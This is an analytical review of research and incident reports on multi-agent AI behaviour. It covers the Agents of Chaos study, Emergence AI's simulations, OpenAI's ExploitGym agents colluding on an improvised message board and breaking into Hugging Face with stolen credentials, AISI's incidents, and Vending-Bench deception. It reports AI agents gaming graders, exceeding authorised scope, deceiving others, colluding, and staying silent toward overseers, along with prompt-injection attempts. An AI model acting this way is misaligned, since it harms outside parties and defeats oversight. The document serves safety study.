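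Some of the evidence supports the claim. In the test with scattered facts, the weaker models could judge the facts almost perfectly when working alone, so their groups failed for a reason other than poor judgement. In a separate test, teams of agents spent 12 hours building a text-based game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicting edits mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5, from a smaller class of model, both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Intelligence seems to help with coordination but not to guarantee it.

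The half about alignment is harder to judge, because Anthropic did not compare how well aligned each model was alone with how it behaved in a group. The fight over the server is a poor example, because an agent that disguises malicious code as a colleague's work isn't well aligned by any ordinary standard. That test may have exposed a flaw in the individual models that easier tests had missed.

A better example is a test in which agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They set up programs that asked for a slot as often as 30 times per second. One agent doing this would probably have been a minor nuisance, but in one run the agents together sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000. No agent had to be malicious for this to happen, because copies of a model tend to make the same choice at the same time. Making each copy more honest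 or more careful about harmful requests wouldn't obviously change that. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six OpenClaw agents in messier conditions for two weeks in February. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own machines, and they could rewrite their own standing instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared a chat server, and the other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another.

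The study describes eleven main cases, most of them failures, and five attacks that did not work. This ratio can't be used as a failure rate, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of what can go wrong and did not write up every unsuccessful attack. People also started most of the agents' actions, so the agents were less independent than the setup suggests. A revised version adds that the researchers did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns owners not to let untrusted people message an agent directly. The results therefore apply best to carelessly secured agents, which may still be common.

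### A harmful document and a false alarm

In the clearest case of a harmful practice moving between agents, a researcher who did not own Ash, one of the Kimi agents, persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the online document in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and then added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and sent a manipulative email to an agent named Flux. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

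Ash then shared the link with a third agent, Jarvis, and explained what the document was for. Shapira and colleagues stress that nobody had told Ash to do this, though they also mention that other agents had asked about the constitution. They do not report that Jarvis followed the document or that Flux shut down, so the case shows that a harmful text passed from one agent to another, but not that it changed the second agent's behaviour.

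Even so, the case points to a gap in the best defence against self-replicating prompts. Papadopoulos and colleagues warned their agents about requests to do something and pass the request on. The constitution, as far as the study describes it, contained no such request, and Ash seems to have shared it out of ordinary helpfulness. An agent looking for the pattern in the warning would have found nothing suspicious.

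In a later test, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and told it that a named man was planning to harm him. The researcher asked Ash to spread the news as widely as possible, including through other agents. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list and tried to post the false accusation on Moltbook. The post failed only because Ash's account was suspended for an unrelated reason. The emails reached only people, but a post would have reached agents too.

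Two other episodes were less harmful but would have been hard to predict. When a researcher told Ash and Flux to keep answering each other, they did so for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process), but they also designed a system for coordinating agents without being asked. In another exchange, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, partly because they carried its own name. It began posting its source code in the channel to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash worked out what was happening but did not step in.

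### Agents that refused, and agents that warned each other

One agent also made another more cautious. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira, the two agents running on Claude, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Later their owner sent a routine reminder to check their email, and both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was "running the same pattern on both of us", starting with friendly questions and moving on to requests that exposed their files. Mira agreed, promised to stop complying with such requests from the researcher, and asked their owner for guidance.

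No researcher had asked the two agents to share information. One agent's careful example changed the other's stated policy, the reverse of what Vaid observed. However, Shapira and colleagues do not describe a later request that would show whether Mira kept its promise. Elsewhere in the study, agents often reported doing things they had not done, so the promise alone is limited evidence.

Another researcher tried to spread a prompt injection by asking an agent to post a fake system announcement on Moltbook. Hidden instructions in the announcement told other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false story about lost data. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised an attempt to steal data and refused to post them. It also refused when the instructions came in an image and when the researcher claimed to have switched off its safety settings. This is a good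 example of safety behaviour protecting other agents, because one agent's refusal kept the instructions from reaching them.

The two Claude agents also resisted a researcher who emailed them claiming to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both recognised the trick, and one called the other's matching verdict "good redundancy". But they had checked the story by asking the owner's chat account, which an impostor would have controlled. If two agents each have an independent 10% chance of being fooled, the chance that both are fooled is 1%. If both rely on the same account, that chance could be close to 10%, and their agreement would add almost no protection.

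Warnings between agents can also be wrong. After Ash wrote a public post about deleting a secret that a researcher had told it, an agent from outside the study put Ash on a list of "arrests" for credential theft. But the researcher had asked Ash to delete the secret, and the email containing it was still in the mailbox.

In this study, the harmful document spread among Kimi agents and the useful warning passed between Claude agents. The two groups also had different owners and faced different attacks, so the choice of model may not explain the difference. Neither group was consistently careful. Jarvis, which ran on Kimi, gave a stranger its owner's bank details but refused to alter the stored emails. Doug and Mira carried out most of the tasks that strangers requested, as long as nothing looked openly harmful.

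### Emergence AI's simulations

In September, *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reported that the company Emergence AI had run eight simulations with leading models. According to the article, the agents had little trouble working together to evade their safety rules and break out of their confines.

Emergence AI does not seem to have published a full report on these eight simulations. Without one, readers cannot judge how often the agents colluded, which models did so, or whether their instructions pushed them towards it. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, because it is developing a product to control agents from outside (*Building the verified control layer enterprise infrastructure depends on*), which customers will need more if safety training fails. The claim may still be true, but this interest is a good reason to wait for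 the methods before relying on it.

Emergence AI had described an earlier study in much more detail in *EMERGENCE WORLD*, which covers five simulated towns, each with ten agents that had to earn energy to survive. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for breaking them, and nothing enforced the bans. The towns had the same characters and differed only in the models that ran them. The table shows one run of about 15 days per town. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) later rebuilt the simulation, and some of the survival figures come from their paper, *Guardrails Between Agents*.

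| Model running the agents | Recorded crimes | Agents that survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) |
| A mixture | 352 | 3 |

The crime totals are misleading because some towns lasted much longer than others. The Gemini and Grok towns both averaged about 46 crimes per day, although Gemini's total is almost four times Grok's. GPT-5-mini's agents committed few crimes, but they also failed to do what they needed to survive, so their low total may reflect inactivity more than caution. The Claude town was peaceful and active, but 98% of its votes on new proposals were in favour. Emergence AI calls this a rubber stamp, and it might have been a weakness if somebody had proposed something harmful.

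The most relevant finding is that Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town, including theft and intimidation. Emergence AI suggests that they picked up unsafe norms from their neighbours, and concludes that safety is a property of the whole population rather than of a single model. The agents' assigned characters can't fully explain the change, because the all-Claude town had the same ten characters and no crime. But the Claude agents in the mixed town also had neighbours who might attack them or take what they needed to survive, so they may have been retaliating or competing rather than adopting their neighbours' norms. A town where Claude agents could read about their neighbours' crimes but were never harmed by them would help separate these explanations.

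Emergence AI says that it ran each town several times with similar overall results, and that it is not making causal claims about the models. In the rebuilt version, Hyland-Wood and colleagues used only Grok agents and found that runs with identical rules varied widely. In two of their studies, one of the ten characters committed 86% to 90% of the crimes. A town's crime total may therefore depend heavily on one character's instructions and on which model plays that character.

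## Incident reports: OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack

Researchers built the simulated towns and shared servers to see what agents would do in them, whereas an incident report starts from something that has already gone wrong. Incident reports are useful because the agents in them dealt with real companies and real people. But nobody writes up the runs in which nothing happened, so the reports can't show how often agents misbehave. Like observed populations, they also usually lack a comparison group.

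In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents attacking a target without authorisation. It published a technical report on the attack in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, is an outside account based on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

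### How isolated agents came to attack a company

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, which proves that it broke in. From 7 July, researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, and each had its own sandbox with no direct internet access. But they downloaded software from one shared store and found they could leave messages there.

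Other agents had done this before. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced odd network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, and decided that the run could continue. On 6 July, after agents had taken control of the store, staff replaced it, which also wiped the board. Two days later, an agent with an impossible task started a new board by asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

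Most of these messages were about cheating. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, so they expected a grader to read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this grader. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

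The agents targeted Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The next day it extracted data from the company's servers, and others followed. About 700 agents joined the attack, running code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloading four private code repositories.

The attack ended when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, not because the agents had reconsidered. Many other agents, including the most important coordinators, had already stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

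The share of agents that joined the attack depends heavily on which agents are counted. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began took part, though some only briefly. The share was about 58% of the 1,200 agents that ever used the board, and under 4% of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Most of the agents launched never found the board, so the 4% figure isn't evidence of restraint. The 90% figure can't be applied to ordinary agents because most of those on the board were already looking for a way to cheat.

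### Agents that knew the attack was out of scope

Wijk and colleagues looked for agents that had mistaken the attack for part of their task, and found none. Many agents recognised that it was outside the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". Reframing therefore explains little here, because these agents knew that something was wrong, unlike an executor that pays a fake invoice.

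The investigators also had a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
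| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter mentioned an assignment, so obedience to other agents was probably not the main reason for joining. Most seem to have joined because they hoped to find something useful, often without a clear idea of what. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely, and an agent may not write down everything that influenced it.

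### Objections, vetoes and silence

A few agents held back. One decided that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another had a key that could have shut down or deleted the company's running machines. It decided on ethical grounds not to use the key that way, but it went on using stolen credentials.

One objection came from an agent called 38148C, which seems to have played a leading part in the attack. Its name matches that of the agent that found the exposed credentials and first got data out of Hugging Face's servers. Another agent had gained access to an email account and asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. 38148C vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving access, and the other agent obeyed.

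If it was the same agent, it was willing to break into a company but objected to a peer sending a polite email to a stranger. Deceptive emails are a standard example of what safety training teaches models to refuse, so this fits the idea that caution about harmful text carries over better than caution about actions. This is only one case, though, and other agents in the attack wrote misleading descriptions to make malicious code look harmless.

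A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered telling a person, and none that tried. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." The test did give agents nobody to talk to, but they didn't look for another way to alert someone, even though some could write to Hugging Face's code repositories.

Some agents reported their worries to the board instead. One saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but its message went only to other agents. Another noticed that no agent had placed a "hold" on some stolen credentials and concluded that it was free to use them. A third announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. These agents still had some careful habits, such as asking first and respecting an order to stop, but they treated the board as if it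 could grant permission that only their principals could give. The Mythos 5 agents that settled their server dispute by a contest had made a similar mistake.

The number of objections is uncertain because Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and agents running on that model had joined the attack. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so it may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. The agents had also falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, apparently as tests.

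### How recruiters pressed other agents

Most of the pressure that Wijk and colleagues describe was meant to get agents to sacrifice their own tasks, rather than to attack Hugging Face. One long-running agent coordinated much of the cheating. It appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own runs. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator.

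The recruiters had a strong argument to use on any agent that had seen its calculated flag. Such an agent counted as "poisoned", because the imagined grader would fail it whatever it did next. One recruiter told a poisoned agent that it had no score to lose, that the experiment "saves hundreds", and that it should "please honor commit". The agent had promised to take part, reasoning "We should obey collective", but then tried to delay by two hours. It wrote that its gut opposed throwing away the remaining budget but that "continuity and fairness says go". It seems to have agreed, though the investigators could not confirm that it carried out the experiment.

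Holding someone to a promise is a form of commitment, the persuasion principle that had the largest effect in Meincke and colleagues' tests. Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about losing its chance to succeed. After others urged it to go ahead, it wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The recruiters had no authority over these agents, yet the agents abandoned the task OpenAI had assigned them. Many believed they had already failed, so they had less to give up. But if an agent will abandon its principal's task whenever it believes it has failed, a hostile peer can make it do so just by convincing it that it has failed.

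### What caused the attack

Unsolvable tasks probably explain why agents went looking for help. In all of OpenAI's tests, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. The ratio of the two rates is

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. That is far too large a difference to be chance. It doesn't explain why the agents went on to attack a company, because an agent with an impossible task can also stop and say so. When models in Manager Coercion Bench could report failure, they almost stopped lying about success, and a similar option might have helped here.

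Very long runs may also have played a part. OpenAI found that agents with larger allowances for reasoning were more likely to use the board. A longer run gives an agent more chances to come across the board, so this finding doesn't show that caution wears down over time. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in any hour, about 10% of agents will find it within 10 hours and about 52% within 72 hours, even if they remain equally cautious throughout. A better test of whether caution wears down would compare how long agents took to join the attack once they had found the board.

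Messages from peers affected how many agents joined the attack. The share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. But the other agents learned from this message how to attack, as well as that a peer had done it. Vaid's agents also copied a peer's cheating far more readily when they could see a working method.

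Some evidence suggests that agents were willing to misuse credentials before this group existed. On 13 May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file, suspected that it came from Hugging Face, and tried to get it with a user's exposed access token. OpenAI does not describe any peer encouraging it. The group may therefore have added more to the scale and skill of the attack than to the agents' willingness to seek unauthorised access.

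The remaining possible cause is the removal of safeguards. Anderson notes that the models had "reduced cyber refusals", which could suggest that OpenAI had removed their safety training. According to Wijk and colleagues, neither model was a "helpful-only" version, the usual term for a model trained without refusals. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It had also left out the standing instructions and automatic reviewer it uses in its products.

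About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. A rough calculation suggests that agents running on Sol were less likely to join the attack. In the investigators' main set of transcripts, 1,074 agents that touched the board ran on the research model and 122 on Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, about 29% of the Sol agents on the board joined, compared with about 62% of those on the research model. Differences in timing or budget could explain the gap. Still, dozens of Sol agents seem to have joined once the outside safeguards were gone, so Sol's own training did not reliably prevent them from taking part.

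### A hundredfold drop with the production setup

Only the effect of the missing safeguards has been tested in anything like an experiment. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. It found that the rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products. The instructions in Codex, the company's programming tool, encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

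This is encouraging evidence for transfer. If the result holds, the models are capable of much more caution, but the test setup did little to encourage it. The result also fits earlier findings that a sceptical prompt made executors trust planners less and that a short warning stopped self-replicating texts.

The wording of the instructions may matter a great deal. ExploitGym's instructions already limited agents to the specified flaw and included a warning that they would fail if they used another. The agents treated this as a rule about scoring and looked for ways around it. A rule about what they were allowed to do to other people's systems might have worked better, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

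The hundredfold figure should be treated with caution because OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the rates nor the number of runs. It attributes the drop to the ChatGPT setup in one passage and the Codex setup in another, and its phrase "can drop" may describe the best result rather than the average. If the original rate was 30%, a hundredfold drop would bring it to 0.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than that would take about 1,000 runs without a failure, since the upper limit after n such runs is about 3/n.

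The comparison also changed both the instructions and the software, so the model may have become more careful, or the software may have left it fewer opportunities. It is unclear whether the agents in this test could read messages from peers. If they worked alone, the result shows that instructions can restore caution in a difficult task, but not that agents would stay cautious while 1,200 peers argued for an attack.

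Even a real hundredfold drop might not be enough at this scale. It would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent had found both the exposed credentials and the first way to get data out, though seven agents would have had far less help from each other. An independent check could catch some of the remaining dangerous actions. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's automatic reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined, and this kind of protection works even when the acting agent no longer behaves cautiously.

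### Mythos 5 agents that left help for later runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents from seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

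In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. One of OpenAI's agents had vetoed this kind of deception, but the Mythos 5 case shows that not all models hold back from it.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Agents can therefore coordinate without a live message board, through any public place that both runs can reach, even if the first run ends before the second begins.

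The causes overlap with those at OpenAI. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behaviour. The agents had no instruction to leave outside systems alone, because AISI had not thought models with alignment training needed one. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that the people they were targeting were real. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation may be less careful.

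### GTG-1002 and agents that saw only a piece

In both July incidents, agents went beyond what anyone had asked of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by contrast, describes hackers who intended harm and used Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributed the campaign to the backing of the Chinese state. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the hackers had about 30 targets, including technology firms and government bodies, and that Claude Code did 80% to 90% of the work.

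According to Anderson, the hackers had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking pieces, which Claude subagents then carried out. A hired security tester might also ask a subagent to check which services a company's computer is running. The subagents may therefore have failed to refuse because they lacked information, rather than because they were less cautious towards another model. The Claude instance that divided the work presumably had more information, unless the hackers had given it a cover story.

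Stronger instructions to stay within bounds might have helped at OpenAI, where agents knew they were exceeding them. Such instructions would help less with a subagent that cannot tell it is doing so. Anthropic's monitoring also failed when the hackers spread the work across agents, and Anderson cites research showing that checking each agent's record separately misses attacks of this kind. A better defence would have to examine the agents' records together.

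### Do copies of a model fail together?

Anderson concludes from these incidents that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave in some situation, other copies are likely to follow. The bad behaviour might spread from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment might trigger it in all of them. Neither requires the model to have a hidden long-term goal. Anderson argues that developers underestimate this risk when they rely on evidence that models have no such goal.

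Such correlation can make a model with a low failure rate dangerous. Suppose 1% of teams meet a situation in which each copy of a model has a 90% chance of misbehaving, and copies never misbehave otherwise. The average failure rate is 0.9%. If agents failed independently at that rate, the chance of ten or more failing in a team of 100 would be less than one in ten million. Because the copies in a team share the situation, the chance is about one in a hundred. Testing agents one at a time would give the same average in both cases.

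Over 90% of one group joined the Hugging Face attack, but that is weaker evidence for the argument than it seems. The group had formed mostly because its members had similar impossible tasks and were already trying to cheat. AISI's results are a useful check because they include every run. Only nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of scope, so most copies of the model stayed in scope while facing similar challenges. Even the nine were not fully independent, because later agents used what an earlier one had left behind.

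The silence of OpenAI's agents is stronger evidence. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of reporting the others, the chance that none would do so is 0.99^1200, or about six in a million. Something they shared must have kept nearly all of them quiet. It may have been their training or the lack of anyone to report to. Repeating the test with a clearly marked way to contact a person would help to distinguish these explanations.

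It is also hard to tell how much of the behaviour spread from agent to agent and how much came from a shared cause. The concentration of unsolved tasks on the board suggests that the environment pushed many agents in the same direction, while the jump from 20% to 90% suggests that they also influenced each other. Researchers could give the same tasks to agents with and without a board, then add agents from another developer. Without the other developer's agents, nobody can say whether it mattered much that the agents were copies of one model. AISI's tests give a small reason for doubt, since one GPT-5.6 Sol run also went out of scope.

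Correlation can also help developers, because an instruction that makes one copy more careful is likely to work on the others. Correlation is most worrying when the same model does the work and the checking. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, preferably from a different family. The investigation gives some support for this advice. One of OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. When GPT-5.6 Sol summarised the episode for Wijk and colleagues, it failed to make clear that the submission was deceptive.

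## Training for exchanges between models: what has been tried and what followed

The incident reports can't show how much of the agents' behaviour came from training, because nobody repeated the runs with differently trained agents. Developers do have some evidence. OpenAI searched old training runs for the origins of its agents' message board, and Anthropic dropped part of a model's training that seemed to be making it dishonest. In both cases, training meant to help models deal with other agents had effects the developer did not want.

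### What a model owes another agent

Under the January 2026 version of Askell and Carlsmith's constitution, Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, users, and operators, who build products on Claude. Any other agent in a conversation, such as one negotiating for the other side, is a non-principal. Claude does not have to follow a non-principal agent's instructions. It should be courteous to the agent if the agent is courteous in return, and may be suspicious if the agent turns hostile.

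Under these rules, a sender's authority depends on its role, not on whether it is a person or a program. A Claude model that starts subagents counts as their operator or user, so they should treat its orders roughly as an employee treats a manager's. It should treat anything they send back only as information. Under the constitution, Claude should also bring the same core values and judgement to AI systems as to people in the same roles, while staying alert to relevant differences. Anthropic's training therefore explicitly aims for Claude's behaviour with people to carry over to its exchanges with other models.

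OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 ranks instructions in a chain of command but gives other agents no rank of their own. An agent's message has the authority of the role it arrives under, and the model has to use judgement about anything in a tool result. The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask first when following them could do serious damage. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still describes the chain of command as the core of the Spec.

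| Message | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An orchestrator's order to its subagent | Has an operator's or user's authority | Has the authority of its slot, within the scope agreed with the user |
| A subagent's report to its orchestrator | Information only | No authority if it arrives as a tool result |
| A peer's request | No duty to follow it | No authority as a tool result, but a user's authority if the application puts it in the user slot |

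The two documents differ most on delegation. OpenAI lists starting subagents, along with hacking and deception, among the high-risk activities that require explicit authorisation. A model that does delegate must make sure its subagents keep to the scope agreed with the user, which covers things like tools, time and money. The subagents must also respect later changes, including an order to stop.

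Anthropic's passage on subagents sets no such limit, so a request could gain authority as it moves down a chain of models. The constitution gives users slightly less latitude than operators. If a user persuades an orchestrator to do something questionable, the orchestrator's subagents may receive the request as an operator's instruction. In principle, OpenAI's same-scope rule prevents this.

Neither set of rules deals fully with a hijacked orchestrator. Under the constitution, Claude should give operators less benefit of the doubt the more harmful their instructions could be. That helps if an instruction looks harmful, but not if the orchestrator has reworded it as routine work.

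Written rules do not guarantee behaviour. OpenAI's document bars models from gathering credentials as a goal of their own, and tells them to act as if side effects are real even when they are probably in a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not behave that way. Another rule, that models must not act as enforcers of law or morality, might have discouraged them from reporting each other. The document gives whistleblowing as an example of such enforcement. Telling a developer that its own agents are cheating is different from whistleblowing, but a model could learn a broader reluctance to report anything. Researchers could test this fairly easily by adding an instruction that specifies whom to tell and when.

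### How practice in delegating spread

OpenAI trains its frontier models to use an official collaboration tool, which lets a model start a few subagents, give them tasks and exchange information with them. According to Anderson, subagent training is the only multi-agent training that frontier developers are publicly known to use.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning of agents in earlier training runs and found rare cases of agents communicating through improvised channels while the tool was switched off. An agent would leave a note in shared storage, often as a memory aid or to test the system. Another agent would find the note, infer that other agents were present, and start asking for help there. On 12 May, for example, an agent that needed a missing file left a message asking any other agent to upload it.

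OpenAI believes the models generalised this behaviour. Working with other agents had helped when they had the tool, so they tried it without the tool. Training then reinforced the habit.

OpenAI tracked unauthorised communication during one of the training runs behind the research model that led the attack. The overall rate stayed roughly flat. More serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply but apparently remained a small part of the total.

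Reinforcement learning could produce this pattern quite naturally. Suppose an agent does something with probability p, and doing it raises its expected score by Δ. In a simple model where training adjusts the log-odds of the behaviour, the size of each adjustment is proportional to

p(1 − p)Δ

Leaving a note as a memory aid may gain the agent almost nothing (Δ close to zero), so training barely changes how often it does so. Getting an answer from another agent can turn a failure into a success, so training makes it more common. When a behaviour's rate, p, is 0.1%, the adjustment is only about 1/250 of what it would be at 50%, so a rewarded habit can stay rare for a long time before its rate rises quickly. The reward also depends on the other agents, since asking for help is useless until one of them answers.

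A developer that tracked only the total number of runs with unauthorised messages could easily miss the change. That total could stay at 1,000 per million while the serious cases, in which a model passes on answers, rose from 10 to 200.

The measurements don't show that the collaboration tool was responsible, because OpenAI did not compare the model with one trained without the tool. The research model had also trained while agents were using an unplanned message board, so it may have learned from the board directly.

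The behaviour could also come from a broader habit, learned in training, of using whatever the model can reach. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised probing of computer systems also increased during training. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its interface had no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. A model with this habit would probably find a message board eventually, even if nobody had taught it to collaborate.

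Anderson reports that OpenAI believes subagent training helped make its agents defer to others. But the evidence from the training runs is mostly about agents communicating, and agents can collaborate without deferring to each other. Only a quarter of the sampled attackers cited an assignment from another agent as a reason for joining. Showing that the training taught deference would still require comparing the same model before and after it.

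Anderson says it would help to know whether Anthropic trains subagents in a similar way, since Mythos 5 agents also coordinated without permission. He would be less worried if subagent training explained most of this behaviour than if models had discovered that coordinating is a general way to score well. That seems right, because a developer can redesign one kind of training much more easily than it can remove every task where coordination improves the score.

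### Training agents to distrust improvised channels

OpenAI plans to expand its multi-agent training and tests so that agents become "adversarially robust over non-verified channels". Presumably the agents will learn not to trust messages they find in places like shared folders. OpenAI also plans to use reward models that penalise misaligned behaviour in more of its training, and to set thresholds for intervening when such behaviour gets worse.

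This should help with message boards like the one in July. It would help less against a hijacked agent that sends its orders through the official tool, as in most of the pipeline attacks. A model that learns official channels are safe might even become less careful with messages that arrive through them. The training would also need to include bad requests from verified senders.

Anderson warns that using a grader model to penalise a bad behaviour that still helps agents earn a high reward puts pressure on them to do it more subtly, or to collude against the grader. Removing the incentive for the behaviour would avoid this conflict. An agent has less reason to ask others for answers if it can solve its task honestly, or can earn credit for reporting that the task is impossible. But OpenAI says it trains at such a large scale that it struggles to ensure every problem can be solved as intended.

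### Training against hostile agents

Anthropic's experience concerns resisting other agents rather than working with them. Much of the public evidence comes from Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for profit. Futurism describes an Arena version of the test, in which several agents manage their own machines at the same location.

Recent Claude models earned a lot of money in these tests, but often dishonestly. In Anderson's summary, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the Arena. Claude Opus 4.7 invented quotes from other suppliers to get better prices. But dishonesty wasn't necessary to win. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 while quoting real prices and refunding its customers, though it also joined price cartels.

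According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Opus 4.7's training included a component on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this component had contributed to misbehaviour and left it out when training Opus 4.8.

In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), testers found none of the deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8 that they had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than the earlier models, so Anderson overstates the change when he writes that the behaviours disappeared. It was also much worse at running its business than previous Opus and Sonnet models.

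Dropping the component also seems to have reduced security somewhat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, although safeguards outside the model closed the gap. In his review of that document, *Claude Opus 4.8*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted some backsliding on prompt injection and adversarial situations, and thought the missing training was the likely cause. The component may therefore have made Opus 4.7 harder to fool as well as more willing to deceive others.

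Askell and Carlsmith describe a mechanism that might explain this. They worry that a model trained to recommend professional help whenever emotions come up, even when this doesn't serve the person, could conclude that it is the kind of entity that puts its own protection first. By the same reasoning, a model that often practises against hostile agents might come to see business partners as opponents. But the component also taught business skills, and practice at maximising profit could have made the model dishonest even without hostile agents.

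To separate the two, Anthropic could train four versions of a model, with both parts, either part alone, and neither. If b is the change in the rate of lying from business training alone, r the change from robustness training alone, and c the change from both together, then

interaction = c − b − r

A large positive interaction would mean that the combination caused the problem, so Anthropic could keep the robustness training as long as it taught business separately. If r alone were large, the trade-off between resisting other agents and treating them honestly would be harder to avoid.

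Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive and power-seeking tactics returned in a later model, Claude Fable 5. The model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. Against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, it was the only model to initiate price collusion. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

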